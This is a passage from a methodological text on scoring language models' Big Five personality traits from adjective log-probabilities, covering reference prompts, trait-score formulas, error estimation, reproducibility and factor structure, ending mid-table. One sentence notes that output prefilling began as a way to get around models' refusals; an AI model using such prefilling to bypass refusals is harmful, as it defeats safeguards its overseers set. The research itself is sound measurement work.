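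Someone comparing several models could instead centre each adjective's scores across the models. This would show which model leans most towards "kind", but adding a model to the comparison would change every profile.

The choice of reference determines what a score of zero means. A bare sentence such as "A single adjective is", followed by the same opening quotation mark, mainly captures how common each word is. This reference works poorly for words that also have meanings unrelated to personality. "Deep" is a likely adjective for water or a hole, so its reference value is too high for a personality word and its corrected score is too low.

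The prompt "A single adjective that describes a person's personality is" avoids this, but its reference values reflect how the model usually describes people. If the model calls nearly everyone kind, "kind" has a high reference value, and subtracting it removes most of that tendency from the score. Wiegreffe and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice questions, where an answer that would suit many questions gets an artificially low score.

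The bare sentence is probably the better main reference for a model's profile, because the researcher can then score the average person separately and compare the two profiles. Running the second reference as well shows which results depend on the choice of reference. Either reference should use the same chat template as the test prompts, or the correction will include the template's effect.

### When the scores and the answers diverge

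A corrected score can look reasonable even when the model would hardly use any of the adjectives. The simplest check is to add up the raw probabilities of all 100 markers. None of them is the beginning of another, so the total cannot exceed one. A total of 0.4 means the list covers a good part of what the model might answer, while 0.001 means only one answer in a thousand would be a listed adjective. In that case, the model may be giving the rest of its probability to words such as "curious" or "thoughtful".

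Suh and colleagues' figures suggest that the total probability may often be low. The top adjective's average log-probability of −5.7 corresponds to a probability of about a third of one per cent. However, an average of logarithms can hide individual stories in which one adjective had a high probability, so the total is worth calculating for each prompt.

Putting the adjectives in the prompt would raise their total probability, but the scores would no longer show how likely the model is to produce them unprompted. A higher total is also not always better. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answer options raised their share of the probability but lowered the accuracy of some pretrained models.

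The wording of the prompt can also hide how an instruction-tuned model would normally respond. Asked about its personality, an assistant might reply that it is an AI and has none. Starting its answer with "A single adjective that describes my personality is" makes that reply much less likely. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) notes that this technique began as a way to get around models' refusals. Because the model might have declined the question without this opening, a study should also report how often it declines when the opening is removed.

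Even when a model does answer, its probabilities can favour a different answer from the one it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six instruction-tuned models 414 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model wrote. In the Llama 2 family, the two disagreed in up to 66 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 13 per cent for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the disagreement. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", C had the highest first-token probability about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

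A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the question changed in irrelevant ways. But the two methods were about equally stable for a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers agreed.

Some of this comes from measuring the probabilities too early, since a model that starts with "Sure" has not yet reached its answer. Cappelletti and colleagues began the model's response with a phrase ending in "my answer is:" and measured the probabilities after it. Average accuracy rose by 2 to 26 percentage points for all eight instruction-tuned models they tested.

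Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had less success with a similar phrase. They used ten models to predict how individual people had answered political surveys, and changed the order and labels of the options. For the largest models, agreement between the versions (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was only 0.32 with the phrase, compared with 0.74 when the models wrote out an answer restricted to the valid options.

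The adjective method avoids some of these problems because it has no option letters and scores the whole word. Wang and colleagues did not test the scoring of whole answers, and they called for others to compare it with written text. Their mismatch rates therefore don't apply directly to adjectives, but they are a good reason to check whether adjective scores match the text a model writes.

Researchers need to check the scores against free answers. They can ask the model to describe its personality in its own words, without starting the answer for it, and see whether adjectives with high corrected scores appear more often than in its descriptions of other people. Sampling completions of the same unfinished sentence at T = 1 would be less informative, because adjectives appear in those samples in proportion to their probabilities by definition, and any mismatch would be due to chance.

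Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so Ahnert and colleagues took the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. Scoring adjectives this way would make each score depend on what the model happened to write beforehand, so the researcher would have to average over several runs. Skipping the reasoning takes less compute, but then the score describes the model in a mode that people may rarely use.

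The full calculation is impossible for many commercial models because the companies do not release the necessary probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues report that OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Hofmann and colleagues left GPT-4 out of several analyses because they could not get probabilities for all their adjectives. A researcher can instead generate many answers and count how often each adjective appears, but this works only for common adjectives. At the average log-probabilities that Suh and colleagues measured, "introverted" would appear about three times in 1,000 answers, and "unenvious" about once in 500 million.

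## Combining adjectives and averaging over the prompt set

With 100 adjectives and four paraphrased prompts, a researcher has 400 corrected scores. Averaging over each trait's adjectives gives one score per trait for each prompt, and averaging those scores over the prompts gives the mean profile.

### The formula

Write c(p, a) for the corrected score of adjective a under prompt p, with the reference prompt already subtracted.

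The trait score for that prompt is the difference between the two poles:

S(p) = mean of c(p, a) over the high pole − mean of c(p, a) over the low pole

For a set of n prompts, the mean, standard deviation and standard error of a trait score are:

M = Σ S(p) / n

SD = √( Σ (S(p) − M)² / (n − 1) )

SE = SD / √n

Subtracting one pole's mean from the other's cancels anything that shifts all the adjectives' log-probabilities equally. If a prompt invites words such as "probably" and so makes every adjective ten times less likely, every log-probability and both pole means fall by 2.3, and the trait score stays the same. But a prompt that invites flattery makes "kind" more likely and "rude" less likely, which raises the agreeableness score.

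Each pole needs its own average because the two poles can have different numbers of adjectives. Neuroticism, for example, has 14 high-pole adjectives and 6 low-pole ones. If a researcher reversed the sign of the low-pole scores and averaged all 20 adjectives, as is common with questionnaires, a prompt that raised every adjective's score by 1.0 would add (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4 to neuroticism, even though it favored neither pole.

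Questionnaires can avoid this problem within each item. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, subtract the log-probability of the low end of the answer scale from that of the high end for each Big Five statement, so a general rise in log-probability cancels before averaging. Goldberg's adjectives do not come in pairs, so a general rise cancels only when the mean for one pole is subtracted from the mean for the other.

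### A worked example for agreeableness

The invented scores below use two adjectives per pole and three prompts.

| | kind | helpful | cold | rude | High-pole mean | Low-pole mean | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| Prompt 2 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Prompt 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

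The three trait scores add up to 5.0, so their mean is 1.67. They differ from the mean by 1.83, 0.33 and −2.17. The squared differences add up to 8.17, and dividing by 2 gives a variance of 4.08. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2.02. Dividing that by √3 gives a standard error of 1.17.

The scores are natural logarithms, so a mean of 1.67 corresponds to a ratio of e^1.67, or about 5.3. On a geometric average, switching from the reference prompt to the three prompts multiplies the probabilities of "kind" and "helpful" by a factor about 5.3 times as large as the factor for "cold" and "rude". How likely "kind" is compared with "cold" also depends on how common the two words are, so that ratio need not be 5.3.

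The ratios for the individual prompts are 33, 7.4 and 0.6. The ratio for prompt 3 is below 1, so a study that used only that wording would describe the model as slightly disagreeable.

### Averaging logarithms or probabilities

Averaging log-probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which a single low value can sharply lower. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5. The ordinary average is about 0.25, but averaging on the log-odds scale gives about 0.03. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for the lower figure on the grounds that experts should be taken seriously when they consider something very unlikely.

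Whether to average probabilities or their logarithms over prompts depends on the question. *ThinkSum* (2022) treats a collection of prompts as a mixture and, in one task, averages the probability of a completion over 25 of them. This average is the chance of getting that completion from a prompt picked at random. Averaging logarithms gives the typical factor by which the prompts change a word's probability, which is closer to what a trait score is meant to measure.

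Theory does not settle the matter. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) identifies cases in which averaging log-odds is exactly right, such as when two sources both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. But three paraphrases given to the same model are not separate sources of evidence about a fact.

In the worked example, averaging each adjective's probability over the prompts before taking logarithms only changes the trait score from 1.67 to 1.65. Averaging the ratios 33, 7.4 and 0.6 has a much larger effect, giving 13.7 instead of 5.3, because prompt 1 dominates the average. Averaging raw probabilities within a pole is worse still, because one or two common words would determine the result. Averaging logarithms is also more practical, because it gives the same answer whether adjectives or prompts are averaged first.

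### Weighting prompts and adjectives

Even with equal weights, the mean depends on which prompts the researcher wrote. Adding a near-copy of prompt 1 that also scores 3.5 would raise the mean from 1.67 to 2.13 and lower the standard error from 1.17 to 0.94, although the new prompt adds almost no information. Dropping prompt 3 from the original set because it "didn't work" would raise the mean to 2.75.

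One remedy is to build the prompt set from a few features and use every combination, so that each version of a feature appears equally often. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* does this with its eight questionnaire formats. Another remedy is to average within groups of similar prompts first and then across groups. Either way, the researcher should fix the weights before seeing any scores.

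Similar prompts also distort the standard error, which assumes independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a correction for test questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

Adjectives can also have unequal weights. When Suh and colleagues looked for the main dimensions in their story data, the one closest to agreeableness had loadings of 0.309 for "kind", 0.267 for "helpful", −0.090 for "cold" and −0.165 for "rude". Weighting the adjectives within each pole by the absolute values of these loadings would raise the example's mean from 1.67 to 1.78. However, the loadings come from one model's descriptions of story authors and may not suit a model's descriptions of itself. Equal weights are easier to defend unless there is independent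 evidence for unequal ones.

### Standardizing the scores

A trait score of 1.67 has no natural scale. Questionnaire scores have a theoretical range, which *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses to put seven questionnaires on a common scale. Adjective scores can't be rescaled this way because log-probabilities have no lower limit.

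Dividing the mean by the standard deviation over prompts gives a standardized score, which is 0.83 in the example. This is useful for comparing models whose probabilities differ in sharpness. If one model's corrected scores were all twice another's, its mean and standard deviation would both double and the standardized score would be the same. But a model can get a high standardized score either by leaning strongly towards one pole or by leaning slightly but very consistently.

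Standardizing across a group of models has the same drawback as centring across them, because every score depends on which models are in the group. Standardizing across the five traits within a model removes the model's overall level, so a model that scores 3 on every trait would look the same as one that scores 0 on every trait.

Kocielnik and colleagues used a control instead. They altered models' internal activity to make the models more or less inclined to take risks, then divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random alterations. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the average random effect. They also repeated the analysis in raw log-odds. A similar control for adjectives could randomly assign the 100 markers to made-up poles many times and measure how large a "trait score" arbitrary groups of words produce. Raw scores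 belong in the report in any case, because readers cannot recover them from standardized ones.

### Three kinds of variation

| Variation | In the worked example | What reduces its effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Between adjectives | "helpful" scores 1.0 above "kind" under every prompt | more adjectives |
| Between prompts | the trait score runs from −0.5 to 3.5 | more prompts |
| Between repeated samples | none | more repeats, if the method involves sampling |

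Differences between adjectives affect the trait score even when the prompts agree. Without "rude", "cold" would be the only adjective at the low pole, and the mean trait score would fall from 1.67 to 1.17.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for how such sources combine. Adapted to the mean score of one pole, with n prompts, k adjectives and r repeats, it becomes:

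variance of the mean = V(prompts) / n + V(adjectives) / k + V(interaction) / nk + V(repeats) / nkr

The interaction term covers prompts that suit particular adjectives, as when mentioning an assistant makes "helpful" more likely but not "kind". Each source of error shrinks only as its own count grows. Going from ten adjectives to 100 does not reduce the error from V(prompts), so a study with a long word list and one prompt can look precise even though its largest source of error is no smaller. In a trait score, only the part of the prompt effect that both poles share cancels.

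In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources of variance were 53 to 70 per cent too small. For the safety ratings, wording explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, while the choice of the model doing the rating explained 44 per cent. A small pilot study can identify the largest source of variance for adjectives.

Whether the choice of adjectives adds uncertainty depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Similarly, the choice of adjectives adds no uncertainty to a score on Goldberg's markers, because that list is fixed, but it does add uncertainty to a claim about agreeableness in general, because another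 researcher could have chosen different words.

### Why repeating the measurement adds little

Reading the log-probability of "kind" does not involve randomly sampling a token, so its variance across repeated measurements with the same prompt is zero in principle.

Miller recommends using token probabilities for this reason. In one of his examples, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, using token probabilities cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. Setting the temperature to zero also removes the randomness, but it rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions in another example.

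Perfect agreement between repeats is therefore no evidence of a good measure. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model graded the same answers twice and gave identical scores. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been for a terrible grader. Varying the wording of the instructions was more informative, but three wordings left the reliability estimate imprecise. In simulated studies, its 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.67 and 0.99.

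Running the same prompt twice on the same hardware can give different probabilities. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on which other requests the chip is processing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts 50 times on four models. For about 90 per cent of the tokens they tracked, the probability varied by less than 0.01 per cent, while for roughly 1 per cent the range reached 5 per cent.

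Those figures make rare words look more stable than they are, because a token with a probability near zero can hardly move on the probability scale. The raw scores behind the probabilities varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens, so on the logarithmic scale "unenvious" may be no more stable than "kind". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the 16-bit format BF16 made the variation between runs almost negligible. A few repeated runs are enough to check that this noise is small compared with the differences between prompts.

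### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation describes how far a single prompt's score tends to be from the average. More prompts give a better estimate of it but do not make it smaller. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the average, and it shrinks as prompts are added. If the standard deviation stayed at 2.02, 12 prompts would give a standard error of 0.58, and reducing it to 0.5 would take 17 prompts.

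The standard error can therefore be tiny even when scores change sign from one prompt to the next. The standard deviation is the relevant statistic for judging what a typical wording would show, while the standard error is used to compare two models' averages.

The meaning of the standard deviation also depends on how the prompts differ. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) distinguishes studies that treat a model as a population of varied responses from those that treat it as one individual. A large standard deviation across assigned biographies shows that the model can play varied characters and is not a measurement flaw, as it would be across paraphrases.

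With three prompts, even the standard error is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is meant for large samples and would run from −0.6 to 4.0 in the example. The t-distribution, which allows for having only three observations, replaces 1.96 with 4.3 and gives an interval from −3.4 to 6.7. Three prompts this far apart therefore do not show whether the average for all reasonable wordings would be positive or negative.

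*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, on simulated sets of three to 100 right-or-wrong answers and found them too narrow. Even with 100 answers, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. The exact figures don't apply to trait scores, which are not right-or-wrong answers, but the warning about small samples still applies.

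The divisor in the standard deviation also matters at this sample size. Miller divides by n − 1, as the formula above does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, prefers n, which would give 1.65 instead of 2.02.

When two models get the same prompts, the comparison between them is often much more precise than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose a second model scores 3.0, 1.4 and −0.9 on the three prompts. Its mean is 0.5 lower than the first model's, and combining the two standard errors as if they were independent gives an uncertainty of 1.6, much larger than the difference itself. But the differences on the individual prompts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the standard error of their mean is only 0.06. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions. The invented scores here rise and fall together unusually closely,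 so the gain in precision will tend to be smaller with real data.

### Resampling prompts and adjectives

If the claim extends beyond the chosen words, the standard error over prompts leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of adjectives. A bootstrap can include uncertainty from both prompts and adjectives. The researcher draws prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, does the same for the adjectives in each pole, and recalculates the mean trait score. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of these scores estimates the total uncertainty.

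The draws have to take whole prompts and whole adjectives. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count responses when people respond to words. If a draw includes one person twice and one word three times, that person's response to that word counts six times. An adjective's log-probability under a prompt is counted the same way.

Drawing individual cells from the table would be a serious error, because scores under the same prompt tend to rise and fall together. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that in a complete table with ten adjectives for each prompt, this makes the prompts' contribution to the variance at least ten times too small. Drawing rows and columns separately slightly overstates the variance in large tables, which is safer than understating it. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this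 kind.

Resampling cannot make up for having very few prompts. With three prompts, one resample in nine consists of the same prompt three times, and resampling the example's prompts gives a standard error of about 0.95, lower than the 1.17 from the formula. Resampling adjectives has a similar problem for neuroticism, which has only six at its low pole. If the claim is only about Goldberg's list, the adjectives should stay fixed and only the prompts need resampling.

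### What another team needs to repeat the measurement

Researchers should state whether error bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, which source of variation they capture and how they were calculated, according to a checklist reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). "Agreeableness 1.67 ± 1.17" omits all three details. A better version is "mean 1.67, standard deviation 2.02, standard error 1.17, over three paraphrases, dividing by n − 1".

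The rest of the report should include:

- the exact model version, the tokenizer, the numerical precision, and the hardware, software and batch size
- every test prompt and the reference prompt, word for word, with the chat template and any opening quotation mark
- the adjectives, their poles, and the treatment of word endings
- the temperature, the averaging rule, the weights and any standardization
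- the number of prompts and how the researchers chose them, including any they discarded
- the trait score for each prompt, as well as the averages

For a model that runs on a company's servers, the date of testing also matters because the model may change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 such services every hour for more than four months in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. At several providers, they detected likely changes at a rate of about one or two per service per year. Shao and colleagues, who give exact model identifiers and dates, compared two prompt wordings but tested one in April 2026 and the other in June. They acknowledge that some of the difference may come from changes to the models. Running all the prompts in the same session avoids this problem.

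The full table of uncorrected log-probabilities is the most useful thing to publish, with one row for each prompt (including the reference prompt) and one column for each adjective. Another team could use it to try different weights, remove an adjective or change the averaging rule without access to the model.

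## Whether the likelihoods follow the Big Five dimensions

A trait score averages words such as "kind", "warm" and "helpful" on the assumption that they measure the same trait, which they largely do in ratings of people. If a model's log-probabilities for the three words varied independently, it would be wrong to call their average agreeableness.

Most of the evidence concerns how models group trait adjectives when they describe people. The evidence on whether models themselves differ from one another along the same five dimensions is much less favourable to the Big Five.

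### Similarities between trait words

Cutler and Condon compared a model's grouping of 435 trait adjectives with the grouping in human ratings. They used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that predicts missing words. They put each adjective in a sentence such as "Those close to me say I have a {blank} {blank} and fearful personality". At each blank, DeBERTa computes a vector (a list of 1,024 numbers) from which it can calculate the probabilities of possible words. They averaged the two vectors to represent the adjective. "Fearful" and "insecure" get similar vectors if DeBERTa predicts similar words beside them.

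Cutler and Condon correlated word vectors rather than measuring the adjectives' probabilities. Their study therefore shows how a model relates trait words to one another and is only indirect evidence about log-probabilities.

The human data came from Saucier and Goldberg, who had collected 507 self-ratings and 392 ratings of peers on the same words. Cutler and Condon calculated the correlation between every pair of adjectives, 94,395 pairs, in both the model data and the human data. The two correlations had the same sign for 75 per cent of pairs. The model's correlations were much stronger, with an average size of 0.25 against 0.09 for the human ratings, probably because individual raters add a lot of noise.

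They then reduced each set of correlations to a few components and compared the loadings with a congruence coefficient:

congruence = Σ x(a) y(a) / √( Σ x(a)² × Σ y(a)² )

Here x(a) is the loading of adjective a on a component of the human ratings, and y(a) is its loading on the model's component. A congruence of 1 means the two patterns of loadings are the same apart from their overall size. The first three components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, and they roughly matched agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Under the guideline that Cutler and Condon adopt, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and only the first component reaches that range.

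Neuroticism and openness matched the components less well. The fourth component mixed the two traits, with high loadings for "emotional", "philosophical" and "complex", and only seven of the 435 adjectives loaded most strongly on the fifth.

Cutler and Condon tried eight sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy, and seven of them gave much the same first three components. The fourth and fifth components varied far more, with an average congruence of only 0.45 between pairs of sentences. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of sentence. Large, recent models recovered three components fairly well, while a model built to detect toxic comments produced only one. None of the 18 models produced separate components for neuroticism and openness.

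Part of the problem may lie in the human data. When Cutler and Condon reanalysed the ratings, agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness appeared with only three components and hardly changed when more were added. Neuroticism and openness were less distinct. They conclude that the case for including these two among the broadest dimensions of personality looks weaker than before, though they still regard both as valid traits.

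A cruder analysis found even less of the Big Five. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, sorted the vectors of 2,818 trait adjectives into six clusters without putting the words in sentences. The tightest cluster contained words such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", and they suspect that the form of the words caused much of the result. Clustering is a poor test of the Big Five because it puts each word in one group and cannot represent a trait with two opposite poles. But word form could also affect results from Goldberg's list, where more than half the low-pole words have a negative prefix and their likelihoods could rise and fall together for that reason.

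### Breaking log-probabilities into components

Suh and colleagues tested the grouping directly on log-probabilities. They had GPT-4 write stories from prompts that assigned one pole of each trait, such as "extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable, and closed to experience". GPT-4 wrote ten stories for each of the 32 possible combinations. They then removed the stories that mentioned the traits, which left 208 of the 320.

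The centred log-probabilities form a table with one row for each story and one column for each of the 100 adjectives. Suh and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to it, a standard way to break a table into simple patterns. An invented table with four stories shows how it works:

| Assigned traits | talkative | quiet | kind | rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outgoing, kind | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
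| outgoing, unkind | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| shy, kind | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| shy, unkind | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The method finds the single pattern, or component, that reproduces as much of the table as possible. A component has a score for each story, a loading for each adjective and an overall strength called the singular value. Multiplying a story's score by an adjective's loading and the singular value gives the component's contribution to the cell for that story and adjective.

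The strongest component here has story scores of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Its loadings are 0.71 for "talkative", −0.71 for "quiet" and zero for the other two words, and its singular value is 5.66. Multiplying the score, loading and singular value for "talkative" in the first story gives 0.5 × 0.71 × 5.66, or about 2, which is the number in the table. This component accounts for the first two columns.

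The next step is to subtract the component from the table and repeat the search on what remains. The second component has story scores of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, loadings of 0.71 for "kind" and −0.71 for "rude", and a singular value of 2.83. After that, nothing is left. In matrix notation, the whole decomposition is:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

X is the centred table, U holds the story scores, Σ the singular values and V the loadings. A component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. The squares here are 32 and 8, so the two components account for 80 and 20 per cent of the variance.

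With the real stories and the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, the first five components explained 74.3 per cent of the variance, and the singular values dropped sharply after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched each component to a trait. The table below lists the words with the most extreme loadings and how often the sign of a story's score correctly indicated the story's pole of the matching trait. Guessing would be right about half the time. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so openness can be the negative end.

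| Component | Matched trait | Highest loadings | Lowest loadings | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extraversion | careless, energetic, disorganized | introspective, quiet, reserved | 90% |
| 2 | Openness | anxious, introverted, withdrawn | daring, energetic, creative | 80% |
| 3 | Agreeableness | kind, helpful, generous | rude, distrustful, complex | 82% |
| 4 | Neuroticism | nervous, anxious, high-strung | rude, unsympathetic, undemanding | 73% |
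| 5 | Conscientiousness | haphazard, shy, disorganized | assertive, efficient, harsh | 80% |

Each component predicted its matching trait better than it predicted any other, which is the best evidence for the matches. The signs of the adjectives also support them, since about 95 of the 100 adjectives have the expected sign on the component for their own trait. Four of the exceptions are openness words: "complex", "introspective", "deep" and "intellectual".

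### Five labels in, five components out

In the invented example, the decomposition finds two components because the four stories combine two labels. The real stories use every combination of five labels, so the decomposition should find five strong components if Llama can recognize the assigned traits in a story. If GPT-4 had received only three labels, the same analysis might well have found three.

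The study is therefore weak evidence that a model's descriptions of people naturally have five dimensions, despite the word "rediscovering" in its title. It is much better evidence that adjective log-probabilities are sensitive to personality. The components separated outgoing authors from shy ones 90 per cent of the time, even though the stories did not name the traits and the decomposition did not use the labels.

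The figure of 74.3 per cent is also weak evidence about the Big Five, because it shows only that five patterns summarize the table well, whether or not they match the Big Five. Five components explained only 22 per cent of the variance in the human ratings that Cutler and Condon reanalysed, where the Big Five are clearest. People's ratings are noisy and cover many kinds of people, while a single model wrote all 208 stories from the same template.

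The components also fit their names only loosely. "Careless" has the highest loading of any word on the component matched to extraversion, and "disorganized" and "haphazard" come third and fourth, but all three words belong to conscientiousness. "Careless" has a loading of 0.27 on this component and only 0.15 on the one matched to conscientiousness. A reader who saw only the words might call this component impulsiveness.

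The match between openness and its component is harder to defend. None of the component's ten highest-loading words is an openness word. They include "anxious", "introverted", "distrustful" and "cold", and the two lowest-loading words are "daring" and "energetic". Four openness words, including "creative" and "imaginative", are among the ten lowest, so the component has something to do with openness. But it looks more like a contrast between anxious, withdrawn people and adventurous ones.

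Some of this mixing may come from the analysis. Psychologists usually rotate components before naming them, which means recombining them so that each word loads mainly on one. Singular value decomposition does not include this step. When Cutler and Condon compared rotated and unrotated versions of the five components in the human ratings, only extraversion stayed the same. Rotating the story components could therefore make them look more like the Big Five, which would be easy to check. Rotation would not remove the problem that the five labels were there from the start.

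Suh and colleagues also used the log-probabilities to predict the traits assigned to each story's author. Predictions using the components from Llama 3.1 70B had an average accuracy of 0.791 over the five traits. Accuracy rose to 0.912 with Lasso, a form of regression that learns from labelled examples which predictors to keep. A DeBERTa classifier trained on the stories reached 0.867, and asking a model directly for the author's traits gave 0.698.

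So the method beats the trained classifier only when it is also trained on the labels, and the components alone do worse. Lasso's lead of 4.5 percentage points is also uncertain, because the classifier was tested on a tenth of the stories, or about 21, so the gap amounts to roughly one story per trait. The figure for direct prompting comes from the earlier paper that introduced the stories, so more than the prompting method may differ. The results table also lists Mixtral-8x22B, but its rows duplicate those for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, probably because of a copying error.

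### Tests with questionnaires and internal activity

*Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Japanese conference study by Zhao, Iwai and colleagues, starts from the lexical approach but uses questionnaire statements instead of adjective log-probabilities. The researchers gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, 120 short personality descriptions, such as "Making friends easily", one at a time. The model rated how well each of 60 statements from a Big Five questionnaire matched each description, which produced a table of 120 rows and 60 columns.

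Factor analysis gave five factors that mostly matched the Big Five. Eight of the 12 conscientiousness statements, for example, loaded on the same factor. Some statements loaded on the factor for a different trait. "Is full of energy" belongs to extraversion but loaded on the neuroticism factor, and "Worries a lot" loaded on the openness factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model this small may rely on keywords and miss the meaning of whole sentences.

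The study has the same weakness as the one with GPT-4's stories, because the 120 descriptions were items from a Big Five questionnaire, 24 for each trait. Both the descriptions and the statements were already sorted into the five traits.

The results look different when the descriptions are not built this way. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the same 60-statement questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 100 invented personas made up of everyday details, such as being a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga. None of the three models reproduced the five-factor pattern found in people.

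The comparative fit index measures how well a factor model matches the data, and 0.95 or more counts as acceptable. For a five-factor model, the better of two set-ups gave 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. The human benchmark, from another Big Five questionnaire, was only 0.71, so the standard is hard to meet, but people still came closer to it than any of the language models.

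They also measured how well the items for each trait agree, using Cronbach's alpha. The average was 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people. Judged by alpha alone, the questionnaire would have looked more reliable for Llama 2 than for people, even though the items did not form the five factors.

All three models also tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. Subtracting one pole from the other would cancel this tendency in a trait score, but in a factor analysis it can still make "talkative" and "quiet" appear positively related.

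These models are now old, and GPT-4 did best of the three, so newer ones might come closer to the human pattern. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the Big Five questionnaire answers of 816 real people and had them role-play those people's answers on nine other questionnaires. The correlations between the questionnaires were much like those in the human data. The result is impressive, but this study too starts from Big Five scores.

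The strongest recent evidence of human-like structure comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), though it does not point to five dimensions. Instead of starting from the Big Five, the researchers used 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable. The public had rated about 2,000 fictional characters on these scales. The researchers had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct respond to situations in the role of characters from each end of a scale. They then took the difference between the model's average internal activity at the two ends as a direction for that trait.

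The researchers then compared the similarities among the 385 directions with the correlations among the same 385 traits in the public's ratings. The two sets of values correlated at 0.77. Naming well-known characters in the prompts increased the agreement, since the model could draw on what people have written about them. On a smaller set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 without them, so most of the agreement does not depend on the names.

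The two main axes in the model were social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists have found in people's impressions of one another since the 1960s. Geng and colleagues regard these axes and the Big Five as different levels of organization, so the finding does not contradict the Big Five. But the finding and the three solid components in the DeBERTa vectors together suggest that models most easily pick up a few broad contrasts from language. All five dimensions appear mainly when researchers build them into the materials.

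### Whether models differ from one another along these dimensions

Factor analysis and singular value decomposition find how the rows of a table differ. In Goldberg's work, each row is a person, so the Big Five are dimensions of difference between people. In the work with GPT-4's stories, each row is a story, and the same model fills in the entire table. If "talkative" and "energetic" are correlated in that table, the model associates being talkative with being energetic in a story's author.

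Big Five structure in a model's adjective likelihoods reflects knowledge about people. It does not show that models differ from one another on those five traits, just as a psychologist's skill at rating strangers on the traits does not show that psychologists differ on them. To find the dimensions on which models differ, a researcher needs a table with one row per model.

Suppose four models can all judge the authors of stories perfectly on all five traits, and their own trait scores are as follows (invented figures):

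| Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 1.5 |
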